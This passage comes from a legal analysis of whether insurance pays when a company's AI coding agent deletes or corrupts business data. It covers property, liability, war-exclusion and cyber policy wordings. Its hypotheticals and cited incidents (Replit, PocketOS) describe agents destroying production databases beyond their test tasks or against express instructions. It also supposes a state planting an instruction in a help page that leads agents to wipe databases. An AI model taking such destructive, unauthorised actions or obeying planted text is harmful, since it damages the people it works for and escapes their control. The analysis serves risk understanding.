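A policy with older or individual wording could pay more, depending on the state. In California, the insurer won in Ward on almost the same facts. A court that followed National Ink might award the $40,000 restoration cost if the policy listed data as covered property. Recovery of the $60,000 in lost income would depend on the interruption clause. Hyplains Beef recovered nothing because its plant kept running, but the policy held by Another Planet, a concert promoter, covered "actual impairment" of operations. A booking company that kept operating on paper records would be better off with Another Planet's wording.

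A claim is harder to make when the data is stored in the cloud. The policies in Ward, National Ink and EMOI covered property at the premises named in the policy, but a hosting provider's disks are elsewhere and the company does not own them. Judge Widener's point that data exists only as a pattern on a machine then weakens the company's claim, because the company did not insure that machine.

Exclusions could defeat any remaining claim to coverage. EMOI's endorsement excluded loss from testing covered property and from its "improper operation". Epley rejected the improper operation argument because a hacker had caused the harm. In Case 1 the company's own agent issued the command during a test task, so both exclusions fit much better than they did in EMOI.

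In Case 2 the clinics want $150,000 from the company, which would turn to its general liability insurer. The ISO form rules out almost all coverage for this claim. The clinics' records are not tangible property under its definition, and the data exclusion applies to any claim arising from their loss, including a claim that reception computers were useless for a day. Another standard exclusion applies to damage to other people's movable property in the insured's care, so the insurer might refuse to pay even if the company had been storing paper files. The clinics might persuade a court, as Calvary did in Massachusetts, that losing data is property damage in a negligence claim. That would make the company liable, but it would not make the insurer pay, because the policy has its own definition of property. The same definition and data exclusion apply to the stranger's $30,000 claim in Case 3.

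The clinics could also claim on their own property policies. Those would have the same $2,500 allowance, and an insurer might argue that the booking company was a contractor the clinics had retained to maintain the system.

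## Silent cyber: how insurers removed unintended cover for computer losses

American insurers removed data from their standard forms while courts were still deciding whether property policies covered it. In London, the pressure came mainly from a regulator that doubted whether insurers knew how much computer-related loss they had agreed to cover.

Silent cyber is possible cover for computer-related loss under a policy that neither grants nor excludes it. In Ingram Micro, for example, a judge held that an all-risk property policy covered computer settings wiped by a power cut. An insurer that covers such losses unintentionally has probably charged no premium for the risk. One virus or faulty update can also disable thousands of policyholders' computers within hours, whereas fires rarely damage thousands of insured buildings on the same day. An insurer that had never counted those policies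 as computer risks might not have set aside enough money to pay the claims.

### What the regulator found

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, studied the problem between October 2015 and June 2016. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), a letter to insurers' chief executives, reported that almost all insurers accepted that silent cyber could cost them money, but that most had no robust way of measuring it. Moulder found it concerning that aviation underwriters let their policies cover it implicitly because they thought the risk was zero or minimal. He also expected delay to make matters worse, because as cyber attacks received more publicity, insurers would find it harder to argue that they had never meant an all-risk policy to cover them.

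The PRA's 2016 consultation paper, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk*, proposed rules only for losses from a "cyber-attack", which would have left out accidental deletion. Kennedys' *The management of cyber underwriting risk* reports that responses to the consultation led the PRA to include non-malicious losses. The final 2017 statement, also called *Cyber insurance underwriting risk*, covers "loss of data, accidental acts or omissions" as well as attacks.

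In its 2017 statement, the PRA told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure but let them choose how. They could charge more and cover the risk expressly, exclude it, or limit the amount they would pay. An insurer could also include the cover at no extra charge if its board had confirmed that the possible losses were properly assessed. The statement remains in the PRA's rulebook.

In May 2018 the PRA surveyed insurers again. Sweeney (2019), in *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported that their estimates of silent exposure in property, marine and aviation insurance ranged from nothing to the full limits of the policies. Differences between their customers explained some of this variation, but she thought much of it came from differing views of the risk. Some insurers estimated that their losses could be comparable to those from a major natural catastrophe in the United States. She told insurers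 to produce an action plan by mid-2019.

### Lloyd's requires an answer in every policy

Lloyd's is a London marketplace in which many separate groups of underwriters sell insurance under common rules. On 4 July 2019 it ordered them to expressly cover or exclude cyber loss in every policy. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) set a deadline of 1 January 2020 for new and renewed property damage policies, with liability insurance and reinsurance to follow in stages. Lloyd's used the PRA's wide definition, so the order applied to accidents too.

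Underwriters could comply by promising cover, but many excluded it instead. In late 2022, *When silence is no longer golden*, advice to Australian businesses from the law firm Allens, described cyber exclusions in non-cyber policies as standard industry practice. Lloyd's still accepted some policies without new wording. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021), these included policies that cover only earthquake, flood or windstorm, because they pay whatever caused the event.

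### The two clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, published two model clauses for property policies in November 2019. LMA5401 excludes cyber loss completely, while LMA5400 excludes it but restores a little cover, which insurers call a write-back. *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026), the association's March list, still includes both for property, engineering and power generation. Insurers may amend the clauses or write their own, but *Cyber Property Damage*, a guide by the broker Lockton, says these alternatives usually exclude at least as much as LMA5400.

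Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020) reproduces the wording of both clauses, which begin with the same two exclusions. Paragraph 1.1 excludes "Cyber Loss", meaning any loss caused directly or indirectly by a cyber act or cyber incident. Paragraph 1.2 excludes any loss arising from the loss of use, restoration or reproduction of data, whether or not there was a cyber act or incident. Both exclusions apply even if something else contributed to the loss.

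A cyber act is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving the use of a computer system, or a threat or hoax of one. A cyber incident is either of two things:

- an "error or omission" involving access to, or the use or operation of, a computer system;
- a computer system's being partly or wholly unavailable, or failing to work.

The definition of a computer system includes software and the cloud, whoever owns or operates them. A deletion on a hosting provider's disks is therefore treated the same as one on the company's own server.

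### Whether an agent's mistake is a cyber incident

Neither half of the definition of a cyber incident mentions an attacker. An agent that empties the wrong database is using a computer system, and most people would call that an error. Until someone restores the data, the system that depends on it is at least partly unavailable.

The policyholder can reply that "error or omission" is an old insurance phrase for mistakes people make at work, and that the LMA wrote these clauses before companies gave agents access to live databases. A language model that produces an unwanted command has not broken down, and the person who started it may have done nothing wrong. But the policyholder will struggle to show what the drafters intended, because the LMA does not publish guidance on the purpose of its clauses and will not release their drafting history, according to *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*.

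Even if only people can make errors, somebody at the company probably gave the agent a credential that reached production or failed to keep a backup out of its reach. Either would be a human error or omission. If nobody erred, the second half of the definition still applies, because it requires only that a system was unavailable. The argument that only people can make errors works best for corruption. If an agent raises every customer's price by mistake, the system stays available, so the insurer has to prove an error. The insurer can still rely on paragraph 1.2 to refuse to pay for correcting the data.

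Policyholders can also ask a court to read the exclusion narrowly, as the Court of Appeal did in Tektrol. Pinsent Masons reported that the policy there excluded the erasure of information caused deliberately by rioters, strikers, locked-out workers or "malicious persons". The virus that wiped one copy of Tektrol's source code arrived in an e-card, and both sides agreed its author was malicious. Lord Justice Buxton nevertheless held that the list described people who interfere with computers on or near the insured's premises. He said that judges in real doubt should read an exclusion against the insurer that wrote it. An insurer that wanted to exclude remote hackers should have put them in a separate clause.

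LMA5400 is the kind of separate clause that Buxton asked for. The UK Supreme Court has since become less willing to read exclusions narrowly. In Impact Funding v AIG (2016), it held that judges should not start with a bias against a clause merely because it is an exclusion. The insurer can add that London drafters know how to limit an exclusion to malicious acts, since the LMA's 2026 list labels two of its motor insurance clauses as "malicious only" exclusions.

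The insurer's literal reading goes too far in some cases, because almost any modern loss involves a mistake with a computer somewhere, even if it is only a lorry driver typing the wrong address into a phone. Allens complains that insurers often draft these exclusions so broadly that they can defeat claims with only a remote connection to a cyber incident. A court might well refuse to apply the clause to such claims, but a deleted database is close to the central case the clause describes. At least for lost data, policies that contain LMA5400 therefore leave little room for what Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, call silent AI.

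A company has even less cover if its policy contains the absolute exclusion published by the International Underwriting Association, another London trade body. That clause excludes any loss caused directly or indirectly by "the use or operation of any Computer System", so the insurer does not have to show that anything went wrong with the system.

### No decision yet on the London clauses

As of early December 2026, seven years after the LMA issued LMA5400 and LMA5401, there appears to be no published judgment interpreting either. The nearest decision is *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London v. Galey Consulting, LLC* (2025), in which the Appellate Court of Illinois considered a different exclusion in a policy underwritten at Lloyd's for a US construction manager. The decision is not binding precedent, and one of the three judges dissented.

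Hackers broke into Brian Galey's email account and posed as an electricity company to which his client, Monroe, owed money. On Galey's instructions, Monroe wired $673,384.17 to the hackers. It then sued his firm for negligence without mentioning the hack, and later tried to collect from the insurers. The policy excluded claims "arising directly or indirectly out of any cyber event". Monroe argued that Galey's failure to check the instructions was a separate cause. The majority held that the exclusion applied because none of his mistakes would have diverted the money without the hack.

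Monroe had also pointed out that the exclusion lacked the wording, found in other standard policies, that makes other contributing causes irrelevant. LMA5400 contains that wording, so a policyholder facing it has even less room for Monroe's argument. Justice Pucinski, dissenting, traced the loss to Galey's earlier failure to protect his computers. That reasoning would not help a policyholder under the London clauses either, because such a failure is itself an omission involving a computer system. CLM (2025), an insurance trade publication, objected that some carelessness by the insured always precedes a successful fraud, so the exclusion would have no effect if the insured could relabel the loss as negligence.

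The Galey policy, however, might be better than LMA5400 for a policyholder whose AI agent makes a mistake. Its definition of a cyber event included hacking and breaches of privacy but expressly left out "technology error", so the exclusion may well not have applied to an accidental deletion. Two businesses insured at Lloyd's could get different outcomes from the same accident, depending on which exclusion their brokers accepted.

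### What LMA5400 gives back

Paragraph 2 of LMA5400 restores cover for physical damage from a fire or explosion that "directly results from a Cyber Incident", unless a cyber act contributed. According to BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a broker's guide, the clauses that London property insurers had used since 2001 also covered a fire that followed a deliberately planted virus. BMS gives the example of a German steel mill where attackers took over the control systems and caused massive damage. Under LMA5400, a fire started by such an attack would be uninsured unless the mill had bought separate cover.

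Paragraph 3 applies to data stored on insured equipment that suffers physical damage the policy covers, such as in a fire. The insurer pays to repair or replace the equipment and to copy the data from a backup. It does not pay to recreate data that has no backup, or for the data's value to its owner. If the owner never replaces the equipment, the insurer pays only the price of blank disks. A firm whose server burns might recover $3,000 for the machine and $2,000 for a technician's time, but nothing for the six weeks its staff spend retyping records.

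LMA5401 has no equivalent of either paragraph. BMS points out that a company with that clause has no cover for its data even after a storm or an accidental fire. A cyber policy may not cover the loss either, because those policies generally leave such physical causes to property insurers.

### Case 1, with and without a fire

The company in Case 1 would recover none of its $100,000 under a property policy containing either clause. Even if it persuaded a court that the deletion was not a cyber incident, paragraph 1.2 would exclude the $40,000 restoration cost almost by name, and the $60,000 of lost income because it arose from losing the use of the data. Arguing that erasing data physically damages the disk, as other policyholders have, would not help, because paragraph 3 pays only for damage that the policy covers, and paragraph 1.1 excludes damage caused by a cyber incident.

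Suppose instead that the deleted database also held the settings for the cooling system in the company's own server room. The cooling stops, and the rising heat ruins $30,000 of equipment before a battery catches fire. The fire does $200,000 of damage to the building, and the company loses $90,000 of income during repairs.

| Loss | LMA5400 | LMA5401 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the deleted data ($40,000) | Excluded | Excluded |
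| Income lost through the deletion ($60,000) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Equipment ruined by heat before the fire ($30,000) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fire damage to the building ($200,000) | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Income lost through the fire ($90,000) | Probably excluded | Excluded |

The company now wants the deletion to count as a cyber incident, since only that restores cover for the fire. The insurer's most obvious answer is that it was a cyber act. The definition covers an act that is "unauthorised, malicious or criminal", so an unauthorised act seems to need no malice, and the company had authorised the agent only to carry out a test task. This argument would be stronger in the Replit case, where the user had expressly forbidden any changes. I think the company has the better argument in the ordinary case.

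 Nobody authorises an error, so if every step outside an agent's instructions were a cyber act, paragraph 2 would restore almost nothing.

The insurer could also argue that the fire did not "directly" result from the deletion, because the cooling failure and the battery came in between. English courts usually take "directly" in a policy to refer to the effective cause of a loss, which need not be the last event before it. In Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union (1918), the House of Lords held that a torpedo had caused the loss of a ship that reached harbour and later sank there in bad weather. On that approach, the deletion is a strong candidate for the effective cause of the fire, unless someone ignored a temperature alarm for hours.

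The write-back for fire in paragraph 2 qualifies paragraph 1.1 but not paragraph 1.2, which separately excludes loss arising from the loss of use of data. The cooling stopped because its settings were gone, so the insurer could argue that paragraph 1.2 excludes the fire despite paragraph 2. A court would probably reject this argument, because most cyber incidents involve some loss of use of data and the cover for fire would then be nearly worthless. But the wording leaves real doubt, which the rule in Tektrol should help resolve in the policyholder's favour.

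Even if the company wins on all these points, paragraph 2 restores cover only for "physical loss or physical damage". Lockton reads LMA5400 as excluding the related business interruption, which would leave the company to bear the $90,000. The company could argue that its interruption cover normally applies whenever the policy insures the underlying damage, but the insurer's reading is closer to the text.

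If an outsider had planted the instruction that led the agent to delete the settings, a cyber act would have contributed to the fire, and the company would lose the $200,000 as well. By contrast, the American ISO form has a small allowance for lost data that covers harmful code but not honest mistakes. BMS notes that some insurers sell separate policies to fill the gaps left by the London exclusions, but these usually exclude accidents and lost data, so they would suit the victim of the attack better than the company whose agent made a mistake.

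## War exclusions: from NotPetya to agents

Under LMA5400, a planted instruction removes the company's fire cover, whoever planted it. If a foreign state planted it, the insurer may also be able to rely on a war exclusion, which property and cyber policies both normally contain.

Insurers exclude war because they cannot price it. They base premiums on past peacetime losses, which are a poor guide to what a war will destroy. One war can also damage thousands of insured properties at once, and London's regulator had the same concern about silent cyber. Insurers at Lloyd's added war exclusions to marine policies as early as the eighteenth century, according to an expert witness in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023). That case tested whether the traditional wording applies to a cyber attack.

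### NotPetya and Merck's claim

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world from Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in updates to M.E.Doc, a program that companies use to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. NotPetya encrypted data and displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their files. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. In 2018 the CIA and then the UK blamed Russia, which denied involvement and pointed out that Russian systems had been hit too (Simmons & Simmons, *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, 2026).

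Merck, an American drug company, received the infected update through a server in its Ukrainian office. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under 26 all-risk property policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies defined physical loss to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of computer data, so Merck did not have to argue that a change to the magnetic particles on a disk was physical damage.

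The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agent. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck disputed this, but the courts did not have to decide who was right.

The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He reasoned that insurers had known for years that states carry out cyber attacks but had left the wording almost unchanged, so Merck could expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. By the time of the appeal, many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight disputed about $699 million of cover. They conceded that the attack might not be "warlike" but argued that "hostile" covers any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm.

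On 1 May 2023 the Appellate Division rejected that argument and held that the exclusion requires military action. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges thought the insurers had stretched "hostile" to its outer limit. They found that no earlier court had applied similar wording outside a clear war or concerted military action. NotPetya had struck an accounting software firm and its civilian customers, so the exclusion did not apply even if a government was behind the attack. The court declined to define which cyber attacks might fall within the exclusion.

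The court's reasoning is open to criticism. The exclusion applied in peacetime and listed governments separately from armed forces, which suggests that a government could take hostile action without using its military. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a critique of the trial ruling, describes NotPetya as an attack by Russia's military arm on Ukraine. If that is right, the court's description of the attack as "non-military" depends entirely on the target. But the insurers could have mentioned cyber attacks in the exclusion, and the judges were entitled to hold them to what they had written.

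The insurers appealed to New Jersey's Supreme Court but settled in January 2024, before the court ruled. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks an English court might well have decided the case differently.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its property insurer, Zurich. NotPetya disabled about 1,700 of the company's servers and 24,000 of its laptops, and Mondelez claimed more than $100 million under a policy that expressly covered damage to data from malicious code. Zurich refused to pay because of an exclusion almost identical to Merck's. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018, and the parties settled during the trial in October 2022 without disclosing the terms. The New Jersey rulings are therefore the main judicial guidance on how the old wording applies to cyber attacks, but they do not bind courts in other states.

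### Lloyd's requirement and the model clauses

In August 2022 Lloyd's went beyond its 2019 order on cyber cover. Unless Lloyd's agrees otherwise, every standalone cyber policy starting on or after 31 March 2023 must exclude war and any state-backed cyber attack that significantly impairs a state's ability to function or its security (Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). The exclusion must also specify whether computers outside the affected state remain covered, and provide a robust way to attribute attacks.

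Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) explains that a state may attack another specifically to disrupt it, so many policyholders could suffer losses at once. It also notes that some state-backed attacks pose no such risk, while some events that are not state-backed do.

The Lloyd's Market Association published four model clauses, LMA5564 to LMA5567, in *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021) and revised them in January 2023. All four exclude loss from war, which the revised clauses define as armed conflict involving physical force, declared or not. They differ in how they treat a "cyber operation", broadly a state's use of a computer to interfere with systems or data.

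| Clause (2023 versions) | Cyber operation that is part of a war | Other cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, LMA5564 | Excluded | All excluded |
| No. 2, LMA5565 | Excluded | Excluded if they do major harm to a state; otherwise covered up to a separate limit |
| No. 3, LMA5566 | Excluded | Excluded if they do major harm to a state |
| No. 4, LMA5567 | Excluded | As No. 3, but computers outside the harmed state keep their cover |

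Each revised clause has an "A" version with rules on attribution and a "B" version without them. Insurers and brokers have added dozens of their own wordings. The association's list, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), notes that the major-harm exclusion in several of these does not apply if the attack hits only the insured. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred its underwriters from using clauses that keep cover when cyber attacks in a war hit computers outside the warring states. Underwriters who want to offer that cover must sell it expressly.

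Many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's still contain war exclusions close to wording from before the Second World War, according to Simmons & Simmons. Holders of those policies can use the reasoning in Merck, at least in the United States.

### What the insurer must prove

*War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the "A" version of LMA5567, is a good example of the modern wording. For its cyber operation exclusions to apply to deleted data, four things must be true:

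- Someone used a computer system.
- The use was "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state".
- The purpose or effect was to disrupt a system or to copy, remove, manipulate, block or destroy information.
- The operation was part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or it turned a state into an "impacted state".

A state is "impacted" if the operation has a major detrimental impact on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health services or utilities. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) excludes every cyber operation, however small, so an insurer relying on it does not have to show that a state was impacted.

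The rules on attribution have changed considerably since the original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* of November 2021. Under that exclusion, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computer stood had blamed another state for the cyber operation. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government took too long or never decided, the insurer had to prove attribution with other evidence.

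The 2023 "A" versions drop the ban on payment. The insurer and the insured must consider any objectively reasonable evidence available, which may include a government's formal statement. The insurer still has the burden of proof. The revised clauses also drop an exclusion for retaliatory cyber operations between seven named states, including China, Russia and the United States.

### The three cases

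The war exclusion does not apply in Cases 1, 2 or 3, even under clause No. 1, because a private company started the agent in each case and no state directed or controlled it. Agents can now do things that once took a government's hackers, but the clauses depend on who was behind the act, not on how sophisticated it was. The result is the same in Case 3 even though the agent entered a stranger's system, perhaps in another country, because a private company's intrusion abroad is not a state operation.

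The deletions also do no major harm to any state. Even if an agent wiped a hospital network's records and stopped emergency care across a country, the insurer could not use these exclusions unless a state was responsible. It would need another, such as one for infrastructure failures.

### The Stryker attack as a test of the threshold

On 11 March 2026 an attack disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American medical technology company with more than 50,000 employees. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) described it as potentially the first known major cyber disruption of an American organisation since joint US-Israeli strikes on Iran. MassDevice reported that a group called Handala claimed responsibility and said it had erased data from more than 200,000 systems and devices.

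Eight days later, the US Justice Department announced that Iran's intelligence ministry had used Handala's website to claim credit for a "destructive malware attack" on a medical technology firm, which it did not name. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that the department believes Handala is a public persona of a hacking unit in that ministry. The National (2026) adds that the court filings attribute the Stryker attack to Handala. An insurer would have strong evidence of state involvement, although claiming credit for an attack does not prove that the ministry carried it out.

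Stryker, however, wrote in its *Customer Updates* (2026) on 15 March that it had found no evidence of malware. Whether the attack used malware would not matter under the model clauses, which cover any use of a computer system to destroy information. An attacker who misuses a company's own administrative tools, or its AI agent, can carry out a cyber operation without malware.

The threshold would be harder for an insurer to meet. Stryker reported disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping, and some hospitals had to reschedule operations that needed personalised implants. Its products remained safe to use, and its manufacturing network was fully operational by 9 April. Rafati, in *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals*, cites a report that prosecutors said the attack had disrupted emergency care in Maryland hospitals. Health care is an essential service under the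 clauses, so the disruption to emergency care is the insurer's best evidence. But the harm must affect the functioning of the state as a whole, and delays at some Maryland hospitals seem well short of that. Simmons & Simmons call it a high threshold and note that nobody has tested how long the impairment must last.

An insurer might not need to meet the threshold. The strikes on Iran involved physical force by states against another state, which is war under the clauses, and the clauses exclude a cyber operation "carried out as part of a war" however little damage it does. Stryker could answer that the timing proves little, that the Justice Department described Handala's activity as psychological operations, and that a maker of hospital equipment is not a military target. The last argument is weaker than it was in Merck, because these clauses expressly mention cyber operations and do not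 require a military target. The insurer would still have to prove that the attack was part of the conflict and did not merely happen during it.

### A state hijacks a company's agent

Suppose a foreign intelligence service hides an instruction in a help page for popular free software. The booking company's agent reads the page during its test task and deletes the production database, and the company loses $100,000, as in Case 1.

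The insurer can argue that the agent deleted the database because it followed the foreign state's instruction, so this was a use of a computer "at the direction of" a state, even though the company's staff did not know it. That argument is stronger than the one the company might make, that it, not the state, was using the agent because the state had only written some text. Criminal law similarly treats the person who planted the instruction as the one who caused the damage.

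Under clause No. 1 the company loses its cover. Under Nos. 3 and 4 it keeps its cover if it was the only victim and there was no war, because the loss of a veterinary booking system is not a major harm to the state. But the same page may mislead agents at thousands of companies. If some of those companies run hospitals or payment systems and the damage is serious enough, the United States becomes an impacted state. The booking company would then lose its cover for a $100,000 deletion, because the threshold applies to the whole operation and not to each policyholder's loss.

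Clause No. 4 makes an exception for computers that are not physically in the impacted state. If only the United States is badly affected, the company keeps its cover if it rents its database from a host in Ireland, while a competitor on the same street with a server in Virginia loses its cover. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* has no such exception, so both would be uninsured. Many small companies do not know which country their database is in, and few would think of it as an insurance question.

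The 2023 clauses exclude only "that part" of a loss that the war or cyber operation causes. If the company's own agent makes an unrelated mistake during the recovery work and destroys another $15,000 worth of records, the company can argue that this part of the loss remains insured. The insurer will reply that the recovery work would not have been needed without the attack.

### A government's own agent makes a mistake

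A state may also accidentally cause damage through its own agent. The Merck judgment discusses two relevant cases about wartime accidents. In Queen Insurance v Globe & Rutgers (1922), two merchant ships sailing in a convoy collided because of faulty navigation. They were in the convoy only because of the war, but the court held that the loss was not a war risk. In International Dairy v American Home (1970), a parachute flare dropped from an aircraft near Saigon drifted onto a milk-processing plant and set it on fire. The court applied the war exclusion because the flare had obviously been dropped in connection with military operations.

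An army might send an agent to disable an enemy's radar network, and the agent might wipe a neutral shipping company's database by mistake. That case is like the flare, because the army was using a computer to destroy information in a war and only the target was wrong. An army's purchasing agent that accidentally deletes a supplier's catalogue is more like the convoy, because the army was using it to order boots and the war was only the background.

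The wording of the model clauses gives some support to this distinction. The clauses define a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer system "to" destroy information, and in ordinary English "to" describes a purpose. An insurer could argue that the word describes only the result. But under clause No. 1, that reading could let an accountant's cyber insurer refuse to pay if a tax authority's agent accidentally deleted records from the accountant's system in peacetime, which nobody buying cyber insurance would expect.

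The original 2021 clauses avoided part of this problem because they required the information to be in a computer system "of or in another state". The association removed that requirement in 2023, but Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) keeps it.

The clauses also separately exclude loss "directly or indirectly arising from a war", whether or not there was a cyber operation. In wartime, the supplier's insurer could argue that the army was buying so many boots, and buying them through a hastily installed agent, only because of the war. The word "indirectly" makes this argument stronger than it was in the convoy case, where the court looked for the proximate cause. But taken to its limit, the argument would exclude almost every accident in a country at war, and a court might well not go that far.

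The exclusion in Merck also covered action by "an agent" of a government, but the drafters had people and organisations in mind, not software. A government's AI agent would more naturally count as the government's own tool, just as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's agent as a tool of its user. The insurer would then not need to rely on the word "agent".

### When nobody knows who was responsible

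A company with a deleted database may first have to find out whether there was an attacker. The logs may show only one destructive command, sent by the company's own agent with valid credentials. If investigators find a planted instruction, it may contain nothing that identifies its author. The insurer still has to prove that the author was working for a state.

Governments can take weeks to say who was behind a cyberattack. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and heated fridges and freezers to about 50°C. France's finance minister said about 700 of 10,000 supermarkets were affected, and eight days later no group had claimed the attack (Hinton 2026, *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*). By 9 November the French government had blamed Iran (Snape 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge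 hacks as brokers confront cyber-physical exposures*). A supermarket insured under the original 2021 clause could have gone about four weeks without payment while its freezers stood empty, even though an attack on 7 per cent of supermarkets probably falls short of major harm to the French state.

The 2023 clauses allow payment during that time, but insurers may still be slow. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) discusses an American indictment of 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Rosanes thinks cyber policies should probably cover such intrusions into businesses, but that claims stall while the parties wait for attribution. Simmons & Simmons suggest that an insurer could meanwhile pay for the emergency response and reserve its right to refuse the rest of the claim.

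Lost income makes up $60,000 of the booking company's $100,000 loss, so an early payment could matter more to the company than the final decision on coverage. If the evidence never shows who planted the instruction, the war exclusion should not defeat the company's claim, because the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies.

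## Cyber and technology policies: whether an agent's mistake is a covered event

A war exclusion matters only if the policy would otherwise pay, and the policyholder has to prove that it would. Cyber insurers pay only for losses from events that the policy defines, so a mistaken deletion by the company's own AI agent is covered only if one of those definitions includes accidents.

Four published forms show how much the definitions vary. Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy* is a UK form, and the Beazley (2021), Corvus and Chubb (2019) forms are for American buyers. Insurers revise their forms and some buyers negotiate changes, so a company has to check its own policy.

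### Security events without an intruder

All four insurers cover attacks. Zurich's definition of "security event" and Beazley's and Corvus's definitions of "security breach" all include unauthorised access, malicious software and attempts to overload a system. Zurich limits malicious software to programs "specifically designed" for purposes such as erasing data, and a coding agent is not designed for such purposes.

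Unauthorised access is harder to rule out. Zurich's definition includes use of a system "by an authorised person or persons in an unauthorised manner", and Corvus uses almost the same words. This wording fits a rogue employee who abuses a password. An agent that wipes a database during a test task also misuses a valid credential, but it is not a person, so the insurer will look at the engineer who started it. If her employer had banned agents from the production system, she used that system in an unauthorised manner and the company has a good claim. If the employer had approved the agent, the company would have to argue that every mistaken command is an unauthorised use. That reading is too broad, because it would leave Zurich no reason to define administrative errors separately.

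Beazley's definition of unauthorised use includes using a computer "in an authorized manner", which is almost certainly a misprint. Read literally, the definition would include an agent acting with valid credentials, but also all ordinary computer use. A policyholder could cite the rule that ambiguous wording is read in the insured's favour, but judges can correct an obvious mistake.

Chubb is the strictest about lost income. It pays for an interruption only if a "Malicious Computer Act" caused it, so an agent's honest mistake does not qualify, whatever the agent had permission to do. Its cover for restoring data is a little wider. It requires a failure of network security, which Chubb defines as a failure in the insured's activities to protect its system, "including" a failure to prevent a malicious act. The word "including" suggests that other failures count too, so a company could argue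 that giving an agent an unrestricted token was one.

### Outages and administrative errors

The other three insurers also cover some accidents. Beazley covers a "system failure", meaning "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems", and pays for both lost income and data recovery. The definition does not depend on who or what caused the interruption, so it is the simplest of the four for a company whose agent has made a mistake. But another Beazley policy covers data recovery only after a security breach, according to a clause quoted in Beazley's online guide to that policy.

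Zurich divides accidents into two kinds. An administrative error is an "accidental, unintentional, negligent act or an error or omission" by the insured or its IT provider while handling data or running a system. A system failure is any other unintentional and unplanned outage, "however caused". An insurer might argue that nobody made an error because the software issued the command, but the outage would then be a system failure, which the same clause covers. After either kind, Zurich covers lost income and the cost of reducing that loss, but it pays to restore data only after a security event or a privacy event.

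Under Corvus's form, an administrative error must be an "error or omission by an Employee or member of the Control Group" (senior managers). The form defines an employee as an "individual", so the agent's mistake does not count. The company would need to identify a human mistake, such as issuing a credential that gave access to production. Corvus promises to pay for data losses resulting from an administrative error, but defines those losses as the cost of restoring data affected by a privacy or security breach. The two clauses conflict, and the policyholder has a good argument that the promise should prevail.

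Under Zurich's form, the company could also argue that the deletion was a privacy event. The term includes the "unauthorised disclosure or loss of" personal information in the insured's care, and a booking database contains customers' names. The insurer could answer that the policy requires data to be destroyed "as a result of" a privacy event, whereas here the destruction was itself the event. It could also argue that "unauthorised" describes the loss as well as the disclosure. The wording is unclear enough that the policyholder has a reasonable chance.

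| Insurer's form | Income lost after an agent's mistake | Cost of restoring the data |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Yes, as an administrative error or system failure | Only if the deletion is also a privacy or security event |
| Beazley | Yes, if the insured runs the computers itself | Yes, on the same condition |
| Corvus | Yes, if an employee's error caused the outage | Arguable, because two clauses conflict |
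| Chubb | No, without a malicious act | Arguable, as a failure of network security |

Salangsang warns that a deletion like the one at PocketOS may have "possibly no trigger" under a cyber policy. The warning is right about lost income under Chubb's form but too pessimistic about the other three forms. A buyer can learn more by checking for a system failure clause than by searching for the word "AI".

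Corruption is harder to insure than deletion. A system with wrong prices keeps running, so Beazley could deny any interruption. Zurich and Corvus also count degraded service, but a computer that displays wrong prices at its usual speed is arguably performing as well as before.

### Waiting periods, retentions and lost information

Insurers do not usually pay for income lost in the first hours of an interruption. A 2023–24 policy from BCS Insurance Company set this waiting period at 10 hours. PocketOS's outage lasted more than 30 hours, so a 10-hour waiting period would have left roughly the first third uninsured. A company that restored its database within an afternoon would have no claim for lost income.

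When the waiting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Zurich and Corvus count from when the computer system is interrupted, whereas Beazley counts from when the insured's business operations are interrupted. If an agent deletes a shop's booking data at eight in the evening, a 10-hour period counted from the system interruption ends before the shop opens. Beazley could argue that its period starts only when the first customer arrives.

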